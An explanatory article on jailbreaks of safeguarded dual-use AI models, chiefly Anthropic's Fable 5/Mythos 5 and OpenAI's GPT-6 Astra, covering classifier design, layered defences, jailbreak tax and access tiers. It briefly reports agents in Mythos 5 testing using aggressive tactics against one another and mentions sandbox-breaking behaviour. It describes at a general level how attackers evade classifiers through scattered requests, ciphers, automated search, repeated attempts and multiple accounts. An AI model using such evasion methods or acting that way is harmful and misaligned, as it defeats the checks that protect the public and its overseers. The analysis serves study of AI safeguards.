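# Jailbreaks of safeguarded dual-use AI models and their effect on release and access

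## One underlying model released in two versions

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards should have blocked. Safeguards are all the measures that keep users from getting harmful help: training that teaches the model to refuse, separate software that screens requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who may use the model. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. In 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released models with hacking abilities so strong that they gave only selected defenders access to those abilities. A jailbreak of the public release may therefore give other users the abilities that the developer had reserved for those defenders.

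Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest case of one underlying model released in two versions. Both came out on 9 June 2026 and went offline three days later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that same day as the date of a US government order that followed a report of a jailbreak.

### Abilities that serve attackers and defenders alike

Many software security abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An online shop may scan its own code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that could let an intruder in, so that it can repair them, while an intruder looks for the same flaws in order to break in. Anthropic cites code scanning as its reason for not blocking all security work, because defenders need it even though the same scan can be the first step of an attack. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems,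 also have a legitimate reason to write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Legitimate and harmful requests may have identical wording but differ in who sends them and whether the system's owner agreed, and a model usually cannot check either.

Some gene therapies travel into cells inside the shell of a small virus, the adeno-associated virus (AAV), and designers need to know whether the shell will still assemble after they alter its genes. Anthropic tested its models on this problem using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. It found that the models outperformed AI systems built specifically for protein work, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

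The link is loose, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, as Anthropic notes, and a better delivery vehicle for a therapy is far from a weapon. OpenAI nonetheless runs a similar test, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as a proxy for some dual-use design abilities. OpenAI gave its model Astra 5,000 labelled AAV sequences and then had it rank 1,100 it had not seen. The ranking correlated with the laboratory results at 0.528, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline. OpenAI had provisionally set the threshold for concern at 0.600.

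### Why a developer splits one model in two

A developer with such a model could restrict it to a few defenders, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Everyone else would then go without the model's help in coding, research and office work, most of which is harmless. The developer could instead release the model to everyone with dangerous topics blocked, but defenders would then lose its help on the topics where they need it. Releasing two versions of one model is an attempt to avoid both problems, and is presumably much cheaper than training a second model.

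The commentator thezvi pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the alternative to Fable for ordinary users was Claude Opus, Anthropic's next most capable line, rather than Mythos. By that comparison, a public version that sends some requests to Opus is still a gain for them, since without Fable they would have used Opus for everything.

The safeguards have to contain a substantial capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the two models, describes a test in which the company's models wrote exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials (221 of 250), compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so these rates don't measure success against real Firefox users, but the gap between Mythos 5 and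 Opus 4.8 is hard to dismiss.

Outside evidence is consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran early versions of Mythos 5 against a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks if it already had access to them. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-run company.

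### What Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained network. Anthropic calls them two configurations of one model. They differ in the safeguards around the network and in who may use it. They cost the same, and Anthropic retains all traffic on both for 30 days, partly to spot new jailbreaks.

| Release | Who could use it | Added safeguards lifted |
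|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The general public, from 9 June 2026 | None |
| Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Project Glasswing partners, from 9 June 2026 | Cybersecurity |
| Biology access, announced at launch | A small number of life-science researchers, in the weeks after launch | Biology and chemistry; the cybersecurity safeguards stay |

As the table shows, "two versions" is a slight simplification. Anthropic described the biology release in one place as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed and in another as a form of Mythos 5. The restricted version is better understood as the same model with certain blocks lifted for certain people than as the model with all safeguards removed.

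The added safeguards are mostly safety classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor traffic and stop the main model from responding when they detect a covered topic. On Fable 5 they cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one), and use of the model to build other frontier language models. The first two carry obvious physical or criminal dangers. Cybersecurity screening has two stages. First, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether the response is blocked.

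When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers as a fallback and the user sees a notice of the switch. By default, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API instead receive a refusal with a category attached, but they can opt in to automatic fallback or build their own.

Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 would often have gotten answers from the older model.

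### The same design at OpenAI and in later models

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement without naming the versions separately. GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction.

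OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a middle level of access, in which approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders, may use Astra for common defensive tasks. The release for ordinary customers is the third level.

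An even closer parallel to Fable and Mythos came a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a Daybreak tier that offers GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, without the cyber guardrails it has elsewhere. A higher tier gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is specialised for security work.

Anthropic kept the pairing in September 2026, when it presented Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together and reported that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. It has also extended the fallback to Claude Opus 5, which sends exchanges flagged as cyber risks to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic also deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. If that worked as intended, someone who got past the model's filters would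 reach a model with weaker cyber abilities, whereas a filter alone leaves the full ability in place behind it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

"Bypass" is a common synonym for "jailbreak". Anthropic applies the term to cleverly worded messages, harnesses (software that drives the model through a task), and setups in which several AI agents work together.

Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour, such as finding a certain kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours in a domain, so an attacker could use the same technique to get help with breaking in, moving through the network and writing the ransomware. This matters because a real attack has many steps. An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one whenever the old one stops working, and each attempt gives the developer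 another chance to notice.

Some jailbreaks do not unlock anything harmful. Developers often block requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these probably innocent requests the safety margin, and it classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests in that margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests just beyond it.

Anthropic has described "universal" jailbreaks in two different ways. In its system card, it reserved the term for jailbreaks that unblock "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Three weeks later, in its post on the return of Fable 5, it referred to a wide range of harmful behaviours. A technique that worked on a third of the tasks in a test might count under the later wording but would not under the earlier one. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore unclear unless the term is defined.

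OpenAI defines jailbreaks more narrowly, as adversarial prompts designed to get around the model's trained refusals and obtain harmful help. Its published jailbreak tests for Astra therefore cover only the main model, without the classifiers that protect the product. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards include the classifiers, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

### Failures that are not jailbreaks

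The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in a prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reads them while working and follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI calls this the indirect form. It also recognises a direct form, in which users try to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using, and this is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. The two problems still need separate measurements. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test, but that result doesn't show whether a user could persuade it to write malware.

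Stealing a model's weights requires no prompting. Fable 5's users send requests to servers that run the model together with its classifiers, but a thief could run the model elsewhere without the classifiers, fallback or monitoring. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority. Preventing weight theft depends on computer security, not on stronger classifiers.

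An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Mythos 5, they gave maths problems to several agents that shared computing resources, and monitoring caught the agents using aggressive tactics against one another to finish their work. A filter for dangerous requests would not catch this, because the request was harmless and only the agents' later actions were a problem. OpenAI accordingly distinguishes misuse, where a person wants the harm, from misalignment, where the model acts against what its users or developers intend, and it monitors Astra's tool use for misalignment.

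### How much rests on the added safeguards

For many kinds of harmful request, the extra safeguards around Fable 5 make no visible difference. Anthropic tested both versions on single harmful requests across 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages. Mythos 5, without deployment safeguards, gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time, and Fable 5, with its safeguards on, did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The refusals here come from the trained model itself, so both versions have them.

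In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic published no separate capability scores for Fable 5, explaining that the classifiers fired so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after the model had worked for 27 turns. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs. Someone who did evade them would get answers from the underlying model instead of Opus 4.8. The underlying model wrote a working Firefox exploit in 88% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has other defences, including training to decline dangerous requests and later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much of this gap they would close on their own. It is therefore unclear how far the public version's safety depends on safeguards added around a model that can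 already do the harm.

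## Why safeguards added to a capable model can be bypassed

The argument that someone will eventually bypass a public version's safeguards starts from the premise that the ability stays in the weights, which the public and restricted versions share. The safeguards therefore control only when the model uses that ability. To do this, they have to judge a user's intent from text, and an attacker can keep changing the text until it gets through.

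### How well each step holds

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same weights, so they have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic also trained the underlying model to refuse dangerous requests, which might have damaged those abilities. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested older models for such damage. They made the models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. The best attacks restored almost all of the original accuracy, so the ability to answer the questions had survived.

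Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cite two studies suggesting that safety training can leave much of a model unchanged. In one, a common type of safety training taught a model to bypass the parts of its network that produce toxic text but left the toxic knowledge in place. In the other, safety training mainly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answers.

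Refusal training and classifiers only control when the model uses an ability. Other safeguards, such as identity checks and account closures, apply to the user and can keep a person from using the model at all, however that person words a request.

The wording of a request for an exploit seldom shows whether it is legitimate, but a safeguard doesn't have to judge intent if the developer is willing to refuse everyone. Anthropic aims to block exploit writing and penetration testing on Fable 5 for all users until it has better ways to limit these uses to people it trusts. The classifier then has to recognise only the subject of a request, which is easier, but legitimate users are refused too. The difficulty of judging intent is therefore a better explanation of why safeguards restrict legitimate users than of why they fail.

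An attacker can reword a request in unlimited ways, and the developer can't anticipate them all, so a bypass is possible. But the reworded request still has to make sense to the model and draw out a useful answer, and every failed attempt leaves a record. The number of possible rewordings therefore doesn't establish how much effort a bypass takes or how much of the model's ability it recovers.

### One request and five layers

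Suppose a user asks a public model for code that breaks into a particular company's mail server. Typically, an input classifier screens the request before the model answers. The classifier fails if the request is disguised. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes "reconstruction attacks", which scatter a harmful request through harmless material.

If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, cite a 2023 account of two ways refusal training fails. Sometimes the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse, and sometimes the request takes a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training never covered.

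An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Attackers respond with obfuscation, getting the model to answer in coded terms that look innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer.

When a classifier blocks a request, a fallback model may answer it, and that model is weaker but still has some ability. If users are notified of the switch, an attacker learns that the attempt failed, which helps in planning the next one. The blocking software can also have ordinary bugs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an error in their test system let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

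Monitoring after the fact looks for patterns across many exchanges. It is the layer best suited to catching attackers who divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, as some of the red-teamers in Sharma and colleagues' tests did. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block. But monitoring comes too late to prevent the first success, and attackers can make the pattern harder to find by spreading the work over several accounts.

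### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of how it builds its classifiers. The method that Sharma and colleagues presented in January 2025 starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, they should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block ways of acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

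The 2025 design has one classifier for input and another for output. At every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer before the user has received all of it.

The 2025 paper describes two systems, but human red-teamers attacked only the first, a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none found a universal jailbreak by the paper's criteria. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Adding a later version to the model raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run it by 23.7%. This version stopped over 95% of a large set of generated jailbreak attempts, but because the red-teamers never attacked it, the paper left open whether a usable system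 would withstand human attackers.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed this a year later. They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This makes coded answers easier to recognize as harmful, but it increased compute use by half. They then had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can be very sensitive. The production version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe takes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision combined its score with that of the second classifier.

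| Design | How it checks traffic | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-style design | Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | A probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and both scores count | 3.5 | 0.050% |

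Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but the new design accounts for only part of the difference. When they rebuilt the older design with their own thresholds, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The new design's reduction in computation is much clearer.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Both papers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's cybersecurity screening also pairs a probe with a second-stage model, but cybersecurity requests are probably harder to screen because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

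### What several layers add up to

Suppose one safeguard layer misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 5%. If the misses are independent, about 0.5% of harmful requests get past both (10% × 5%).

If the two layers' misses are not independent, the calculation must replace the 5% with the share of harmful requests that the second layer misses among those that got past the first. If that share is 30%, then 3% of all harmful requests get through. In the worst case, the first layer also misses every request that the second layer misses. Then 5% get through, ten times the original estimate, and the first layer adds no protection.

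Two layers of safeguards are likely to miss the same attacks when developers build them from similar models and train them on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Using different kinds of detector should therefore bring the chance of an attack getting past both layers closer to the product of its chances of getting past each one.

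Sharma and colleagues tested how much each added safeguard reduced the success of attacks, using a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time after refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5%. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for an unprotected model, probably because the red-teamers had reworded many questions so heavily that they no longer asked for the harmful information.

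A filter's average miss rate is also a poor measure of how well it stops attackers, who choose the requests most likely to get through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) calculate that the expected damage per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least damage that such an output does. This bound holds however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic.

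### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts.

If the provider closes the attacker's account after 50 attempts, the chance of success falls to about 22%. If the provider allowed 500 attempts, it would need a filter that misses a tenth as often to get the same result. Account bans and monitoring can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the classifiers. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open another account, so it depends on how well the provider can recognise a banned user who returns.

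Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and they can reuse a technique that works until the developer blocks it. But 500 variations on an idea that the classifiers reliably catch may all fail.

One detailed answer may also be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues offer a simplified model in which a weapons project has many steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This protection depends on the steps being independent, and a universal jailbreak removes it because a technique that works on one step will probably work on the others.

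### Whether a jailbreak restores the full ability

Someone who bypasses Fable 5's safeguards reaches the same network that Mythos 5's users have, but often through a contorted prompt that may make the answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax and define it as (B − J) / B, where B is the share of questions the original model answers correctly and J is the share the jailbroken model answers correctly among those it doesn't refuse. Because refusals are excluded, the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the attack works.

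"The Jailbreak Tax" reports tests of eight kinds of attack on three Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though not every attack was tested on every model. The share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, called the jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks in which a second model rewrote the request reduced accuracy on math problems the most, while attacks that relied on many example dialogues reduced it little.

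The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, is much smaller for recent models. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the stronger models were better at decoding.

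One attack used automated search to find text that misleads the classifiers. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. When Zhu and colleagues tried it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three models, 92–100% of the prompts got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. For this attack, they found no relationship between how well a jailbreak evaded the classifiers and how much ability the model lost. They recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

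That advice seems right for questions with short answers, but there is less evidence on longer tasks. The average performance loss across models was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agentic biology task, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6. Hacking a network is more like that task than like a multiple-choice test, so the loss there could also be substantial. However, the 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for hacking, because it comes from one experiment in a different field.

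Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average is a poor guide to the attacks that can. Some complex ciphers got past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. The automated attack didn't cause that loss, which shows that a capable attacker can avoid it.

A bypass may also fail to unlock the abilities unique to the restricted version. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 withdrawal exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5. Because the versions share weights, a bypass could in principle unlock the model's full ability, but each technique must be tested to see how much it unlocks.

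### Claims that perfect filtering is impossible

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Several theoretical papers claim to prove similar results, but their proofs depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Amer and colleagues build on the halting problem, the classic computing result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. It follows that no filter can perfectly identify programs that will at some point carry out a harmful action. If a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any harmless program finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

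If a model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect filter for any given rule about its outputs exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for each string, whether the rule forbids it. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Amer and colleagues note that real models have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs and a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. They add that the theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a filter with infinitely many possible errors might almost never make one in ordinary use.

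In their framework, a monitor can perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one. This is a good reason to control what an AI agent does instead of trying to predict its actions from text. Such monitoring helps less when a user copies an exploit out of a chat and runs it elsewhere, because the provider can't observe or stop what happens next.

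The proof by Ball and colleagues relies on the difference in computation between a model and its filter. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. A prompt could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. A large model would have time to solve it, but a much faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that this works for at least one model, which they construct specially to recover and follow the hidden instructions. They don't prove that Fable 5 would do so.

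It is realistic to assume that the filter is weaker than the model, since a filter of equal size would make each answer much more expensive. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5, and the second-stage classifier in Anthropic's production system is a retrained Haiku 4.5. But a classifier can block a message that looks encoded without decoding it, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts at coded communication. That defence would fail against Ball and colleagues' prompts, because the prompts hide the puzzle in the word choices of text that reads like an ordinary prompt. Most of the ciphers Zhu and colleagues tested are much easier to spot.

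Ball and colleagues also conclude that output filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Their proof covers some filters that use more computation than the model, and it depends on a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. Anthropic's probes read the internals, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them, but that isn't evidence that they work.

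*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Its main theorem assumes that prompts form a continuous space, that small changes in a prompt produce small changes in the rewritten version, and that the defence leaves harmless prompts unchanged. Under these assumptions, at least one prompt exactly on the boundary of what counts as unsafe must pass through without being altered. The theorem doesn't describe classifiers that block requests well, because a small change in a prompt can switch the result from passing to refusal. For a finite set of prompts, the paper shows that a complete defence has to lose information by giving different prompts the same result, as blocking does when many different requests get the same refusal.

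Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any fixed system of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends this result to AI guardrails. However, the theorem alone doesn't show that a guardrail will fail on requests anyone would want to make, such as a request for malware.

These proofs are a good reason to distrust a promise of perfect filtering. They are much less help in deciding whether to release a particular model, because that depends on how often attacks succeed and what resources they require, neither of which the proofs determine.

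### Removing the ability from the weights

A developer can try to avoid the problem by ensuring the public model never has the dangerous ability. One way is to filter the relevant material out of the training data. Another is unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines filtering the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Separate classifiers offer little protection for such models because a user can run the model without them. The researchers trained models on filtered data and tested their knowledge of hazardous biology and other subjects. Filtering somewhat reduced the models' general knowledge. Filtering in several stages generally made this loss smaller but was slightly less effective at keeping out hazardous knowledge. The version most resistant to tampering combined strong filtering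 with further safety training.

If removing the ability works, it also protects against misuse of stolen weights, which classifiers can't do. But defenders need that ability, so the developer would have to maintain two sets of weights instead of releasing one underlying model in two versions. With data filtering, that could mean training two models from an early stage. Unlearning would take less computing, since the developer could apply it to a copy of the finished model, but it might only hide the ability, as refusal training does. The developer would have to check whether jailbreaks or a little retraining could bring it back.

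Removing dangerous information is also likely to be harder in cybersecurity than in biology. Information about making a particular pathogen may be concentrated in relatively few texts. But finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, and Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with debugging, secure coding and malware analysis. A model that had never read an exploit might still work out how to write one from its general knowledge of programming. Users could also put the missing information in their prompts.

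Anthropic took a more modest step with Opus 5 by leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training. This keeps the programming knowledge that ordinary users need, but it leaves defenders with a weaker tool unless they have access to another model.

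## Where the line between allowed and blocked requests is drawn

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in a public model has to decide which requests may use it. Identifying a jailbreak requires knowing what the developer meant to block. In June 2026, Anthropic counted vulnerability finding among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers blocked, so a prompt worded to make Fable 5 search a program's source code for flaws was a bypass. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of the next version could make such searches freely, so the same wording would no longer be a bypass in that version.

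### Anthropic's four classes of cyber request

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four classes, mainly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Class | Examples | Reason for its place | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the possible harm is great | Block all |
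| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Security professionals do this work every day, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Use leans towards defence | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing software patches | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

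Some prohibited techniques have routine defensive uses. A security team may try to get a test program past its own antivirus software to check whether it works. Anthropic prohibits help with this anyway, because the technique is common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

Anthropic blocks high-risk dual use for everyone on Fable 5, so a penetration tester who got round the classifiers to do an authorised job would have jailbroken the model, even if the job harmed nobody.

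Requests in different classes can also look very similar. Taking malware apart to learn what it does is benign use, while debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst might reasonably ask for both in one conversation if a sample is broken and they want to get it running to observe it.

The four classes leave out some harmful activity. The cybersecurity classifiers do not cover cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, is also not a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

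### Vulnerability finding

Anthropic classifies finding vulnerabilities as high-risk dual use, which it aims to block, if other widely available models can't easily find them. It considers the work low-risk if other models or tools can already find the same flaws.

The argument for allowing the easier searches is that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same information. Anthropic points out that the US government has long favoured responsible disclosure of newly found flaws for similar reasons. Attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit writing even where it permits the search. It also wants to keep attackers from using Fable 5 to find the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

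This rule makes the line depend on what everyone else's models can do, so a serious bypass can become trivial without anyone fixing it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month would have helped an attacker greatly, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing, because scanners and existing models can already do so (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

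The rule is hard to apply, partly because a model's abilities depend on the software harness around it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes a Prague company that used a much smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to replicate the few Anthropic cyber capabilities that outsiders could verify. Much less counts as beyond the reach of other models when they run in their best harnesses than when they run in an ordinary chat window. Anthropic's list doesn't specify which comparison applies.

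An input classifier processes a request to search code before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. The output may reveal a flaw, but an output classifier would also have to assess whether other models could have found it. The classifiers presumably rely on rougher signs, such as how complex the target is.

Anthropic moved to a simpler rule with Fable 5.1. All users can search source code for vulnerabilities, as they already could with Opus 5, but Anthropic still redirects scans of binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute closed software. A classifier can probably tell source code from a binary much more easily than a difficult flaw from an easy one. The rule also favours defenders somewhat, since a company can read its own source code and outsiders often can't, though anyone can read open-source code.

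The new rule probably allows some searches that the July list would have classed as high-risk. With its safeguards relaxed, the model behind Fable 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's strongest model was still ahead of its rivals in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Anthropic didn't name the firm, so the figure is hard to check.

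### The safety margin

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic knew that users would find this frustrating.

The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use. A jailbreak that reaches only the margin might get Fable 5 to list the services running on a public web server. Free tools already do this, so the attacker gains little even though the classifier has failed. If the same jailbreak also produced working exploits, it would have gone past the margin to the abilities that Anthropic built the classifiers to block.

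A bypass of the margin still matters for two reasons. Requests in the margin are probably harmless, but Anthropic blocks them because a few may be harmful, and a technique that opens the margin to many users will let those few through. The technique may also work on more dangerous requests that nobody has tried yet, and it takes further testing to show that it doesn't.

### The price of a stricter setting

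A wider margin can block many more harmless requests while catching only a few more harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A looser classifier setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting catches 99.5% and blocks 8%, which means it catches 45 more harmful requests and blocks 69,930 more harmless ones.

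| Result | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 995 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 79,920 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 8.7% | 1.2% |

The stricter setting stops 45 more harmful requests and blocks 69,930 more harmless ones, or 1,554 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worth using only if missing a harmful request is at least 1,554 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of a request for help with a biological weapon, but it is much less clear for a request to scan a website.

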